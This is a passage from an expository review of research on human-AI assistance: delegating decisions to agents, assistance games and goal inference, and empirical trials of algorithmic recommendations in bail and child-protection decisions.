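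For example, suppose u is 0, 1, 2 or 10 in four equally likely groups, and w has a variance of 4. If the user keeps every decision, the average loss is 4. If the agent serves all four groups, the loss is 15.7. If it serves the first three and leaves the last to the user, the loss is 1.5, the lowest possible. When the groups are equally likely and ordered by u, the best set to serve always consists of adjacent groups, so with 20 groups the designer has to check only 210 sets.

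### Redesigning a delegate from observed use

These calculations require the designer to know every group and the correct action in every case. A company with less information could release a general-purpose agent, see what people use it for, retrain it on those cases and repeat. The company then needs to know the correct actions only in the cases people hand over. Greenwood and colleagues show that this process always stops, because no round increases the average loss and there are only finitely many sets of groups.

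The procedure can stop too early, at a local optimum where another round changes nothing even though a different design would be better. In the ticket example, suppose the correct amount for a wedding in a busy market is 2.2 instead of 10. The general-purpose agent pays 1.6 in a busy market, and its loss is 0.18 on each kind of trip. The user's loss alone would be 0.25 on holidays and 1.21 on weddings, so they hand over both, and the company sees no reason to change the agent. But if the agent were built only for weddings and the user handled holidays, the average loss would fall to 0.125.

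Greenwood and colleagues simulated the process on 1,000 random problems for each combination of the number of features the user and the agent could see. The table shows how often it found the best delegate:

| | Agent sees 1 feature | Agent sees 6 features |
|---|---|---|
| User sees 1 feature | 39% | 86% |
| User sees 6 features | 26% | 52% |

When both saw many features, the final delegate was usually almost as good as the best one, even when the two differed. However, in all these problems the correct action was a sum of independent parts, so a designer with full information could have calculated the best delegate directly. The simulations don't show how well redesign works on harder problems, where a designer would need it most.

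### Whether people hand over the right cases

A specialised delegate is riskier if people misjudge when to use it. In the original ticket example, the specialised agent loses its advantage over the standalone one if the user mistakenly hands over a third of their holidays. The agent can't reject these holidays because it can't distinguish them from weddings, so the company has to make clear what the agent is for.

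Such mistakes are likely. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) found that people handed over more decisions when they believed more strongly that the AI was accurate, so wrong beliefs would lead to wrong handovers. People also have to know their own abilities, but according to *Collaborative Intelligence in Sequential Experiments* (2024), Fügener and colleagues found that they often don't, while AI systems tend to be better at judging their own. This favours deferral when the program has most of the relevant information and good records of how people perform.

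People may also keep a task for reasons unrelated to accuracy. In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026), people's preferences about delegation depended partly on how much they valued taking part in the activity. Someone who enjoys planning holidays may never hand over the planning, however good the agent is. Greenwood and colleagues' results don't necessarily hold for such users, but the designer can still apply the same principle by building the agent for the trips that users do hand over.

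## Helping when only the person knows the goal

An assistant that helps someone find a file, cook a meal or build a house may know how to reach every possible goal but not know which one the person wants. Here the goal is the private information U. People can state part of it, as shoppers do when they describe a product, but the assistant has to infer the rest from their actions, often during the task.

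### Inferring a goal from actions

Fern, Natarajan and colleagues (2014), in *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance*, treat this as planning under uncertainty. Their assistant sees the situation and each of the person's actions, and has a model of how people with each goal behave. After every action it updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule:

P(goal | action) is proportional to P(goal) × P(action | goal, situation)

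Suppose a user is equally likely to be looking for an invoice or a photo. They open a folder that 90% of people looking for the invoice would open, but only 30% of people looking for the photo would. The probability that they are looking for the invoice rises to 75%. The assistant then chooses the help with the best average result, weighting each goal by its probability.

Planning the best help over many steps is very hard. Fern and colleagues prove that it is PSPACE-complete, which means it is as hard as any problem that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory and unlimited time. But a simple rule works well if wrong help does no harm and people always accept help that suits their goal. Among the goals that are still possible, the assistant offers the action that suits the largest share of the probability. Each time the person turns an offer down, the goals that remain possible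 have at most half the probability of those before. The number of wrong offers is therefore at most

log₂(1 / P(goal)),

where P(goal) is the probability of the true goal at the start. With 1,000 equally likely folders, the assistant makes at most nine wrong offers.

Fern and colleagues tested assistants of this kind with 12 graduate students, who fetched wood, food or gold on a grid of 49 cells separated by doors. The assistant tried to open the right door before each move. Two versions of the assistant saved 55% and 51% of the actions a person would need alone on the shortest route. Opening doors at random would have saved 25%, and an assistant given the goal would have saved 78%. The students lost nothing when the assistant opened a wrong door, so the task suited the method.

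### The assistance game

In that model, the person has fixed habits and doesn't try to make their goal clear. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, make the person a player too. In their model, now usually called an assistance game, R is an action the assistant takes instead of just a message:

1. Chance picks a goal U and a starting situation. Both sides know how likely each goal is, but only the person sees which one it is.
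2. The person takes an action D and the assistant takes an action R. Each sees what the other did.
3. Both receive the same payoff, Y(D, R, U), which may also depend on the situation. The situation then changes.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat, and each later payoff counts for a little less than the one before.

A solution is a pair of rules, one for the person and one for the assistant, that gives the highest expected total payoff. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that at least one such pair depends only on the current situation and the assistant's current beliefs about U, so neither side has to keep track of the whole history.

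The assistant receives the same payoff as the person, so it has a reason to learn the person's goal, and the person has a reason to teach the assistant. Older methods, known as inverse reinforcement learning, infer what people want from how they act, but leave out the teaching because they assume people act as if nobody were watching.

An example from the same paper shows what this assumption can cost. A paperclip is worth θ to the person and a staple is worth 1 − θ, and the assistant starts out considering every θ from 0 to 1 equally likely. The person makes two items. The assistant then makes either 90 items of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose θ is 0.49, and the assistant assumes that people always take the best immediate action:

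| Person makes | Worth | Assistant then makes | Worth | Joint payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two staples | 1.02 | 90 staples | 45.90 | 46.92 |
| One of each | 1.00 | 50 of each | 50.00 | 51.00 |

Making two staples is the best immediate action, but the assistant can infer from it only that θ is below one half. If the person makes one paperclip and one staple instead, they lose 0.02 immediately but gain 4.10 from the assistant's better choice. In general, two staples lead to a joint payoff of 92(1 − θ) and one of each leads to 51, so one of each is better than two staples whenever θ is above 41/92, or about 0.446. By symmetry, it is better than two paperclips whenever θ is below about 0.554.

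### When the assistant has to adapt too

In the paperclip example, the person can get a good result from an assistant that expects no teaching. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, give an example with two goals in which that is impossible. A person and an assistant are building a shape from blocks. Two blocks are already in place, one on top of the other, and the person adds one more before the assistant adds the last. The wide shape needs both new blocks at the side. The tall shape needs one at the side and one on top. Each correct block earns 1 and each wrong one loses 1:

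| Person, then assistant | Payoff if the goal is wide | Payoff if the goal is tall |
|---|---|---|
| Side, side | 2 | 0 |
| Side, top | 0 | 2 |
| Top, side | 0 | 2 |
| Top, top | −2 | 0 |

Suppose the assistant starts with a 20% probability that the goal is the wide shape. A person who acts as if alone always begins at the side when they want the wide shape, and begins at the side or on top equally often when they want the tall one. A block at the side is therefore twice as likely if the goal is wide, which raises that probability from 20% to only 33%. The tall shape is still more likely, so the assistant puts its block on top. If the person begins on top instead, the assistant is certain that the goal is tall and puts its block at the side. Both cases produce the tall shape, so a person who wants the wide one can't get it.

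Now suppose the person begins at the side only for the wide shape and always begins on top for the tall one, and the assistant interprets the first block this way. The assistant then knows the goal after one move. The payoffs above give these results for each combination of behaviour and assumption:

| How the person acts | What the assistant assumes | Wide | Tall | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
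| As if alone | Person acts as if alone | 0 | 2 | 1.6 |
| Signals the goal | Person acts as if alone | 0 | 2 | 1.6 |
| Signals the goal | Person signals the goal | 2 | 2 | 2.0 |
| As if alone | Person signals the goal | 2 | 1 | 1.2 |

The person and the assistant can arrive at this convention without discussing it. Only someone who wants the tall shape would begin on top, so the assistant can be sure of the goal when it sees that move. This makes it less likely to make a mistake, which gives people who want the tall shape a small reason to begin there. A block at the side then comes to mean the wide shape.

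Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that one round of such reasoning finds the best pair of rules whenever each goal ends up with its own signals and signalling carries no penalty. The calculation then takes about as long as planning for a known goal. The result doesn't cover the paperclip example, because the signal there carries a penalty of 0.02.

They also argue that an assistant that expects signals gives people more control, even if its model of them is inaccurate. In this example, it lets the person get either shape. But the last row of the table shows that control helps only people who know how to use it. With these numbers, an assistant that expects signals is better only if more than half of its users signal. Real people may not, since some students in the door experiment took the same path to a goal whatever the assistant did.

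### Learning while helping

A more conventional program first learns what the person wants, for instance from ratings or demonstrations, and then optimises for that estimate. Shah and colleagues argued in 2020 that an assistant does better if it learns and acts at the same time. Such an assistant can still choose to learn everything first, so its best plan can't be worse on average than the conventional one, provided its model of the person is right.

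Learning the person's goal while helping is often better than learning it first. Suppose an assistant is cooking for someone who wants either soup or curry. Both need the same 20 minutes of chopping and then 10 minutes of different work, and the person can't answer questions for the first 20 minutes. An assistant that learns first has to wait, and finishes after 50 minutes. One that learns while helping does the chopping, then asks, and finishes after 30. If the answer is soup, it also never needs to ask how hot the curry should be. *Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems* (2022) similarly argues that learning while helping is more efficient because the assistant can reduce its uncertainty where its decisions depend on it.

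An assistant that is unsure of the person's goal can also act in ways that keep several goals within reach. *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (2024) compares two methods in a puzzle with doors, keys and gems. One picks a goal at random, weighted by probability, and follows the best plan for it. The other picks the action with the lowest expected cost over all the goals. When the quickest plan for the most likely goal would have put another likely goal out of reach, the second method kept both achievable.

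Fern and colleagues used a similar average, but they point out that it is calculated as if all doubt about the goal will disappear after the next step, so it places no value on actions that would remove the doubt. A cooking assistant using it might chop the vegetables but would see no benefit in asking which dish the person wants. To value a question, the assistant has to look further ahead, which takes more computation.

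### Building houses in Minecraft

Until recently, researchers had solved assistance games only for tiny problems. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, trained an assistant for a game with more than 10^400 possible goals, compared with fewer than 20 in earlier studies. A person builds a house in an environment based on Minecraft, and the assistant helps without seeing the plan. The world has 1,100 positions, each either empty or holding one of nine kinds of block. The person and the assistant both gain 1 point for each action that brings the building closer to the plan and lose 1 for each that takes it further away.

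An assistant trained with PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning method, learned to build almost nothing because most of the blocks it placed early in training were wrong. Even with extra rewards for the correct blocks it placed itself, it built only 7% of the house. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore separated prediction from the choice of actions. Their neural network estimates which block belongs in each position and what the person will do next. A search procedure adapted from AlphaZero, the chess and Go program, then uses these predictions to simulate sequences of actions and choose one.

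Training took far more games than people could play, so the researchers needed a simulated person, and they compared eight. Those that had learned only to maximise the payoff predicted real people's actions poorly and built too quickly, completing about 80% of a house in three minutes, while real people completed 25%. Those that only imitated recordings predicted actions well but built too slowly, completing about 9%. The researchers chose one that combined imitation with planning, which completed 26%. They had trained it on just 18 recorded sessions with five people.

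With this simulated person, they compared their assistant with two others. One predicted the person's next actions, much as autocomplete does, and the other also learned to imitate an expert human assistant:

| Assistant | Share of house built by assistant | Person's building actions |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 245 |
| Predicts the person's actions | 2.3% | 240 |
| Imitates an expert assistant | 2.9% | 241 |
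| Trained in the assistance game | 26.0% | 179 |

Real people then built the same house once for practice, and then alone and with each of three assistants in random order. They needed significantly fewer building actions with the new assistant than alone. On a five-point scale, they rated its helpfulness 3.1 on average, compared with 1.7 for the imitating assistant and 4.0 for a human expert. Participants were impressed that the new assistant removed the remaining wrong blocks after they had removed one or two.

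This shows that assistance games can work with real people and a very large number of goals. The comparison with imitation is less convincing, because the imitating assistant learned from only nine sessions with the expert. The researchers also did not compare their assistant with one trained on human ratings, the usual method for chatbots. And the participants had a specific house to build, whereas people in daily life often have only a rough idea of what they want.

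### What a pair can learn from scratch

The Minecraft assistant trained with a simulated person whose behaviour didn't change. In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) ask what a person and an assistant can guarantee if both have to learn to work together. In each of T rounds, the person sees a goal, which may change from round to round, and acts. The assistant sees only the action and responds, and both then learn their shared payoff.

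They measure success by assistance regret:

α × (total payoff of the best fixed pair of rules) − (total payoff the two sides earned)

The best pair of rules, one turning goals into the person's actions and the other turning those actions into the assistant's responses, is the pair that would have earned the most over the same rounds. With α = 1, the person and the assistant would have to match this pair's earnings. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues give a guarantee for α = 1 − 1/e, which sets the target at about 63% of those earnings.

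Finding the best pair of rules is difficult because there are so many. Ten goals and five possible actions on each side already give more than 30 billion pairs. The researchers simplify the problem by treating the assistant's rule as a menu, in which each item combines one of the person's actions with the assistant's response to it. The person can then pick the item that best suits their goal. Adding an item helps less when the menu already has many, so fast methods can find a fairly good menu.

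Suppose the person has two buttons and six possible goals. The assistant can attach one of three responses to each button. Response A satisfies goals 2, 3, 4 and 5, response B satisfies 1, 2 and 3, and response C satisfies 4, 5 and 6. A fast method that starts with the most useful response picks A first, and its second response can then add only one more goal. The best menu is B and C, which satisfies all six. With many buttons and responses, this becomes a hard problem called maximum coverage. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove that no efficient method can guarantee more than 63% of the best possible result in every assistance game unless RP = NP, which would mean that fast randomised methods exist for a large class of problems that computer scientists believe to be hard.

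In their learning method, the person's algorithm works out a good pair of rules and changes it rarely, while the assistant tracks which response to each action has been earning the most. Assistance regret over T rounds then grows at most in proportion to T^(3/4), ignoring logarithmic factors. If the two sides agree on a code before they start, regret grows only in proportion to T^(1/2), the best possible rate. The code lets the person announce a new rule for the assistant through a sequence of actions, so the assistant doesn't have to discover it by trial and error. Halving the average regret per round takes about 16 times as many rounds at the slower rate and four times as many at the faster one. Nobody knows whether the faster rate is possible without a code.

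The guarantee is of limited use for judging real assistants. It applies only if the person also follows the prescribed algorithm, and few people would. It is also relative to the best pair of rules, not to what the person could achieve alone. If someone could earn 70% of the best joint payoff without any response from the assistant, a guarantee of 63% wouldn't rule out harm. But 63% is a limit for the hardest cases, and many practical problems may be much easier. In the block example, a pair can reach 100%.

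### When the assistant has the wrong model of the person

All these methods infer goals from actions, so they need to know how the two are connected. A common assumption is that people choose each action with a probability proportional to

e^(β × value of the action).

A person with a high β almost always picks the best action, and one with β = 0 picks at random. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found in simulations that an assistant learned best from a person when it assumed a moderate β. If the assistant assumes the person acts at random, it learns nothing from their actions. If it assumes the person always picks the best action, it can't tell apart the many goals for which that action is best.

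This formula treats mistakes as random, but many human mistakes are systematic. Suppose a shopper always clicks the first product in a list out of habit, and the first product is from the same brand each time. If the assistant counts each click as evidence of 4 to 1 that the shopper prefers this brand, three clicks raise the probability from 50% to 98%, although the clicks don't depend on the shopper's taste. Watching for longer only makes the assistant more confident. Listing the products in random order would let it separate habit from taste.

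Other errors are harder to separate from preferences. In an interview with AXRP (2020), Rohin Shah describes someone who would rather have two chocolates in 31 days than one in 30 days, but who takes the single chocolate when the thirtieth day comes. An assistant that assumes consistent preferences might conclude that this person always prefers one chocolate a day earlier, and arrange next month's order accordingly. Shah's research tries to learn both the biases and the goals from behaviour. But the final choice alone fits both a patient person who gave in and a person who always preferred to get less sooner. Behavioural data also cannot settle whether the assistant should serve the person's earlier preference or the later one, so the designer has to decide.

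*Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems* cites a 2021 study by Chan, Critch and Dragan, who found that people's biases can make their behaviour more informative about what they want. They also found that an assistant can infer goals badly if its model of the biases is wrong. This kind of assistance can therefore still work when people are biased, but an accurate model becomes more important.

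People may also still be finding out what they like, as when they try new restaurants. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (2019) simulates people who repeatedly choose between options and learn from the results. An assistant with the right model of how they learn improved the results of all four imperfect learning strategies in the study. But an assistant that assumed they already knew their tastes and made only random mistakes could leave them worse off than having no assistant.

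The true goal must also be among those the assistant considers. In Fern and colleagues' approach, the designer has to list the possible goals in advance, and they say it isn't clear how an assistant could learn the list from observation. If someone wants a folder that isn't on the list, the assistant will grow more confident in whichever listed folder best fits their actions.

### Several people, or no inferred goal

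An assistance game assumes that the person and the assistant share a goal. This assumption can fail when the designer's aims differ from the person's, or when the assistant serves several people who disagree. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) studies the second case, in which people may have a reason to mislead the assistant. Suppose one of two housemates wants the shared living room at 20 degrees and the other wants 24. An assistant that learns their preferences and minimises their total squared discomfort will choose 22. But the first housemate can get 20 by pretending to want 16.

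Fickinger and colleagues explore how far the sacrifice involved in pretending limits such behaviour. If the assistant learns by watching the temperatures people set in their own bedrooms, the first housemate has to sit in a bedroom at 16 degrees to mislead it. This makes actions more trustworthy than statements that require no sacrifice, but the protection is weak if the pretence is brief and its benefits last for years.

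Some researchers avoid inferring goals. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) warns that even a slightly wrong estimate of what someone wants can make an assistant's help very harmful. It instead trains assistants to increase a person's empowerment, roughly how much their actions can influence what happens next. Such an assistant might unlock every door instead of guessing which one the person needs. This makes sense when people know what they want and only lack the means to get it. But more control doesn't always lead to better choices. In the experiments with shortlists, people decided more accurately when a program removed some of their options.

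## Testing whether the help improved the choices

An assistant that misreads its user can seem helpful while leading to worse results, and so can a recommendation or a risk score. To find out what the help achieved, a designer has to compare the outcomes of four kinds of decision:

- Person alone: E[Y(D_alone)]
- Algorithm alone, if its recommendations took effect directly: E[Y(R)]
- Assisted person: E[Y(D)]
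- Rational user, an ideal Bayesian with the same information as the assisted person: E[ max over d of E[Y(d) | H, R] ], where H is again everything the person knows before the message arrives

The first three show whether the help was useful and whether it achieved complementarity. The gap between the assisted person and the rational user is the improvement still possible from using the same message better.

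### Why agreement is a poor measure

People can agree with an algorithm more often without making better decisions, although agreement is easier to measure than the quality of decisions. In the bail trial that Ben-Michael and Greiner analysed, a program in Dane County, Wisconsin, recommended either cash bail or release without a deposit. The judge's decision matched the recommendation in 69.9% of the cases where the judge didn't see it and 75.5% of those where the judge did. The share of wrong decisions did not change significantly.

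Outside pressure can have the same effect. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that just before the vote, judges up for re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants. Defendants' misconduct hardly changed, and the judges soon went back to their usual decisions.

Standalone accuracy answers a different question, which is whether the algorithm should decide by itself.

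### Separating a poor signal from poor use

Wu, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *The Rational Agent Benchmark for Data Visualization*, propose working out how a rational agent would do in the same experiment as real people. They developed the method for charts, but it works for any message. Before the experiment, comparing the agent's results with and without the message shows how much improvement is possible. If very little is possible, even the best display will have almost no effect. After the experiment, the benchmark helps to show whether people failed to extract information from the message or extracted it and then chose badly.

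Suppose three hospitals each have 100 patients, 50 of whom are ill. As before, treating an ill patient gains 20 and treating a healthy one loses 30. The doctors have no other information, so without help they treat nobody and gain 0. Each hospital then introduces a program that flags 50 patients, and the doctors record which patients they think are probably ill before deciding whom to treat.

- Hospital A's program is weak, and only 32 of the flagged patients are ill. The doctors judge all the flagged patients to be probably ill and treat exactly those.
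- Hospital B's program is better, and 40 of the flagged patients are ill. But the doctors judge 30 flagged and 10 unflagged patients to be probably ill, and treat those 40. Of these, 26 are ill.
- Hospital C has the same program as B. The doctors judge all the flagged patients to be probably ill and treat them, but also treat 20 others as a precaution. Of the 70 patients they treat, 44 are ill.

| Hospital | Rational user of the flags | Rational user of the doctors' judgements | Doctors' actual decisions |
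|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| B | 500 | 100 | 100 |
| C | 500 | 500 | 100 |

All three hospitals gain the same amount, but for different reasons. Hospital A needs a better program, and training its doctors wouldn't help. In hospital B, the information is lost before the doctors form their judgements, so a clearer display or training might help. Hospital C's doctors understand the flags but treat people they don't think are ill. The hospital should find out whether its doctors fear blame for missing a disease or have different aims.

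The benchmark is easiest to calculate in a laboratory, where researchers control the information, as in the hiring experiment. In a hospital, nobody records everything a doctor notices, so a benchmark based on the records may be too low, and a good doctor could beat it. The benchmark can also be too high if researchers estimate it from a few cases with many recorded facts about each, because coincidences in those cases can then raise the estimate.

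### Finding information that nobody has used

Guo, Hartline and colleagues (2024), in *Unexploited Information Value in Human-AI Collaboration*, use the same idea to search for missed information. They treat people's decisions as a signal and calculate how much a rational user who sees only those decisions would gain from also seeing some fact S. In the notation for marginal value, this is

v(S | D) = v(D, S) − v(D).

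If the result is close to zero, either people have already used the fact or it has little value for this decision. If it is large, the fact could have improved their choices. The same calculation with the algorithm's output, v(S | R), shows what the algorithm has missed, and v(S | D, R) shows what neither has used. Researchers can also reverse the calculation to look for evidence of private information. If v(D | X) is above zero, people's decisions contain useful information that isn't in the algorithm's data.

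Some facts are useful only alongside others, so Guo and colleagues average each fact's contribution over every combination of the other facts. If two facts are worth 10 together and nothing separately, each gets a value of 5.

Guo and colleagues applied the method to an earlier experiment by Groh and colleagues, in which people judged whether videos were genuine or manipulated, first alone and then after seeing a computer model's prediction. The model had been right about 65% of the time on other videos. Of seven features that people had labelled by hand, a flickering face had the most unused value for unaided people and the least for the model. Seeing the prediction reduced the value people left unused, but they still left much more unused than the model did. Telling people to look for flickering might therefore help more than just giving them a prediction, although Guo and colleagues didn't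 test this. The method can find only information that someone has recorded.

### When the outcome depends on the decision

A court learns whether a defendant would cause trouble before trial only if the judge releases them, just as an employer rarely learns how good a rejected applicant would have been. Researchers call this the selective labels problem.

Ben-Michael and Greiner show that randomly deciding when the judge sees a recommendation solves part of the problem. Suppose the results for 1,000 defendants in each group are:

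| Group | Released, no trouble | Released, trouble | Detained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 560 | 140 | 300 |
| Judge with recommendations | 540 | 110 | 350 |

Nobody knows how many of the detained defendants would have caused no trouble. But random assignment makes the groups alike, so apart from chance, the same number G in each group would cause no trouble if released. The judge wrongly detains G − 560 people without recommendations and G − 540 with them. Whatever G is, the recommendations therefore cause 20 more wrongful detentions, and they prevent 30 wrongful releases. They are worthwhile if a wrongful detention is less than 1.5 times as bad as a wrongful release.

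This works only if the recommendation affects the defendant solely through the judge's decision, and if seeing recommendations in some cases doesn't change how the judge decides others.

Comparing the judge with the algorithm alone is harder, because no group of defendants had their cases decided by the algorithm. The outcome is missing when the algorithm would have released someone on whom the judge imposed bail, which happened in 9.4% of cases in the Dane County control group. Ben-Michael and Greiner work out the best and worst possible results for these cases, which gives a range instead of a single figure. The range is narrower when the judge and the algorithm agree more often.

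The ranges were narrow enough to show that the program alone would have imposed more unnecessary cash bail than the judge. For failure to appear in court, the judge was clearly preferable if an unnecessary cash bail was at least 1.63 times as bad as a wrong release. For new violent crime, that threshold was only 0.35. The best rule for when to show the recommendations would have shown them only in cases with several signs of high risk, and it would have cut errors by only about 1 percentage point.

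These are interim results from a trial with one judge. The method also counts cash bail as correct for anyone who would cause trouble if released without it, even if bail would not change their behaviour.

### Judges who override recommendations

The Dane County program recommended cash bail in 36.5% of the control cases, while the judge imposed it in 25.2%. The program might have done worse because it was stricter, even if it ranked defendants by risk as well as the judge did. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, avoid this problem by comparing each judge with a program that releases the same share of defendants, starting with those at lowest risk. If a judge overrides the program only because they are more lenient, the defendants each would release will have the same misconduct rate, so any difference comes from how well the judge ranks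 defendants.

The researchers studied 37,855 cases and 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic US city. The judges overrode 12% of the program's recommendations to release and 54% of its recommendations to detain. To estimate how detained defendants would have behaved if released, the researchers used the fact that the court assigned judges to cases almost at random. Suppose that among defendants below some risk score, judges who release 80% see misconduct in 14% of those released, and judges who release 90% see it in 16%. Extending this trend to 100% suggests that 18% would misbehave if all of these defendants were released. The researchers repeated this for many risk scores.

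At the same release rate, the judges' overrides raised misconduct by an average of 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. About 90% of the judges did worse than the program and the rest did better. Nearly 70% of the judges made overrides no better than random. These results depend on extending the lines correctly and on judges having no legitimate aim apart from preventing misconduct, but they were similar with other methods and definitions of misconduct.

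The better and worse judges used the recorded information in much the same way, but differed in how they used information the program didn't have. In a survey, the worse judges gave more importance to demographic factors such as race, while the better ones gave more to mental health, substance abuse and financial resources. The worse judges also detained more low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which another defendant had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release.

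This suggests that laboratory results may not carry over to real courts. Participants in the hiring experiment had reliable private information, but much of what real judges add may be noise. In McLaughlin and Spiess's model of judges who fear blame, overrides improve decisions on average, but for most of the judges in this city they made decisions worse. Before designing recommendations that leave room for private information, a court should check whether its judges' overrides improve decisions.

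The study doesn't show whether the program helped the judges, because no judge worked without it. It also doesn't justify letting only the best judges override the program, because the estimates for individual judges are too imprecise to reliably identify the best ones.

### When people's responses change

Like the hiring experiment, evidence from real courts suggests that people respond differently when the rule changes. Albright's *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* studied a natural experiment in which bail judges received explicit recommendations in some cases but not in others. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in marginal cases. Testing a risk score on its own therefore won't show what happens when the same score comes with a recommendation.

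Responses can also change while the rule stays the same. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, found that only 51 of 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance dealt with this. They compare people with four different histories. Suppose these are doctors' results in week 10 of a trial:

| Weeks 1 to 9 | Week 10 | Correct decisions in week 10 |
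|---|---|---|
| No help | No help | 75% |
| No help | Help | 80% |
| Help | Help | 78% |
| Help | No help | 72% |

Wang and Baiocchi define four effects, here in percentage points:

- The global effect compares constant help with no help: 78 − 75 = +3.
- The immediate effect compares help for the first time with no help: 80 − 75 = +5.
- The habituation effect compares constant help with help for the first time: 78 − 80 = −2.
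- The skilling effect compares people who have just lost the help with people who never had it: 72 − 75 = −3.

The global effect is the sum of the immediate and habituation effects. A trial that measured only the global effect would show a gain of 3 points, but not that the benefit had shrunk or that the doctors had become worse at working alone. A shrinking benefit can mean that people follow the program too readily or have started to ignore it, so Wang and Baiocchi suggest follow-up interviews. If the immediate effect is negative and the habituation effect is positive, people should practise with the program before using it on real cases.

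To measure all four effects, they propose a stepped double wedge design. It randomly assigns people to have help throughout, to have none, to start without help and gain it in a later period, or to start with help and lose it in a later period. A trial with five periods has ten such schedules, so every period after the first includes people with each of the four histories.

Many trials instead randomise each decision, which can misstate the benefit if people respond differently to the help as they gain experience with it. Suppose regular use makes doctors agree with a program 20 percentage points more often, whether or not it is right. If the program is right 80% of the time on a yes-or-no question, this raises accuracy by 20 × (0.8 − 0.2) = 12 points. In a long trial that gives help on a random half of decisions, doctors get half the exposure, so the trial detects only 6 of those 12 points.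 If doctors instead start to ignore the program because they tire of its mistakes, the trial overstates the benefit.

The double wedge design avoids this bias, but its results are noisier. In simulations where people came to rely on the program more, the design needed at least 175 decision-makers to estimate the global effect more accurately than randomising each decision when the change was large, and about 3,700 when it was small. If only the global effect matters, giving each person either constant help or none is more efficient. When colleagues influence one another, everyone in a team or hospital may need to follow the same schedule.

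### Two trials in child protection

Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, tested a program that helped social workers in a Colorado county decide which reports of child maltreatment to investigate. It gave each child a score from 1 to 20 for the risk of being placed in foster care within two years. The score mainly summarised the family's history with the agency, which workers could also look up, and did not reflect the new allegation. Teams of about five workers discussed each report and decided together. The trial covered 4,681 children and randomised, by household, whether the team could see the scores.

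The researchers measured harm by hospital visits, which hospitals record whether or not the agency investigates. With the scores available, injury admissions fell by 21% (p = 0.068). An index combining six kinds of visit often linked to maltreatment fell by 0.05 standard deviations (p = 0.046), about a ninth of the difference between children who went into foster care during the trial and those who didn't. All six measures fell, but none fell significantly at the 5% level. The researchers had chosen the six measures in advance but not the index.

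The teams didn't investigate more children in total, or more of those with high scores, but they chose better. Children they decided not to investigate later suffered less harm than their counterparts in the control group, although this difference was significant only at the 10% level. Investigators found injuries in about 11% of the children they visited, compared with 6% in the control group. The teams' notes also mentioned family structure and changes over time more often, which suggests that the scores changed what workers paid attention to.

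A study that measured how often workers followed the scores would have found almost no effect. Following them more closely might not have helped, because a child at high risk doesn't necessarily benefit from another investigation. The workers also knew that the scores left out the new allegation, so they could tell what information they had to add. This fits the sales-forecasting experiment, in which people did better when they saw the algorithm's inputs. But the workers decided in teams, unlike participants in most laboratory studies, and the trial didn't test which of these features mattered.

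The same workers handled both groups, so anything they learned from the scores may have carried over to the control group and made the benefit look smaller. The benefit was similar in the first three quarters of the trial, which gives no sign of such learning, but these estimates are imprecise. Grimon and Mills calculate that the workers with the scores probably did better than the algorithm would have alone. The trial had no group in which the algorithm made the decisions, so the evidence for complementarity is weaker than the evidence that the scores helped.

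A second trial, by Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo (2026) in *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*, randomised access to a risk score for 4,752 referrals in Northampton County. People responded quite differently from those in the Colorado trial. Supervisors who saw the scores gave more services and foster-care placements to the children at highest predicted risk, and later maltreatment referrals fell. In Colorado, the scores had no significant effect on later referrals. Referrals are a less reliable measure of harm than injuries because they depend on who notices and reports a problem. Still, the two trials give good reason to think that a simple risk score can help professionals with real cases, whether or not they give more attention to the cases with the highest scores.

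### What to change when the results disappoint

| Failure | How it shows in the data | Design change to try |
|---|---|---|
| The message adds too little | A rational user gains almost nothing from it | Give the program new data, or train it on what people miss |
| People don't extract the information | A rational user gains a lot from the message but little from people's judgements | Simplify the message or point to the facts people miss |
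| People understand the message but choose badly | Their judgements would support better decisions than they make | Clarify the objective, or change how the organisation assigns blame |
| People override good advice | Assisted people do worse than the algorithm at the same release rate | Train people on past overrides, or limit when they can override |
| People stop looking for themselves | They order fewer tests or spend less time when they have help | Ask for their own judgement before showing the message |
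| The benefit fades | The immediate effect is positive and the habituation effect negative | Give advice in fewer cases and repeat the training |
| People lose their skills | The skilling effect is negative | Schedule regular practice without the program |
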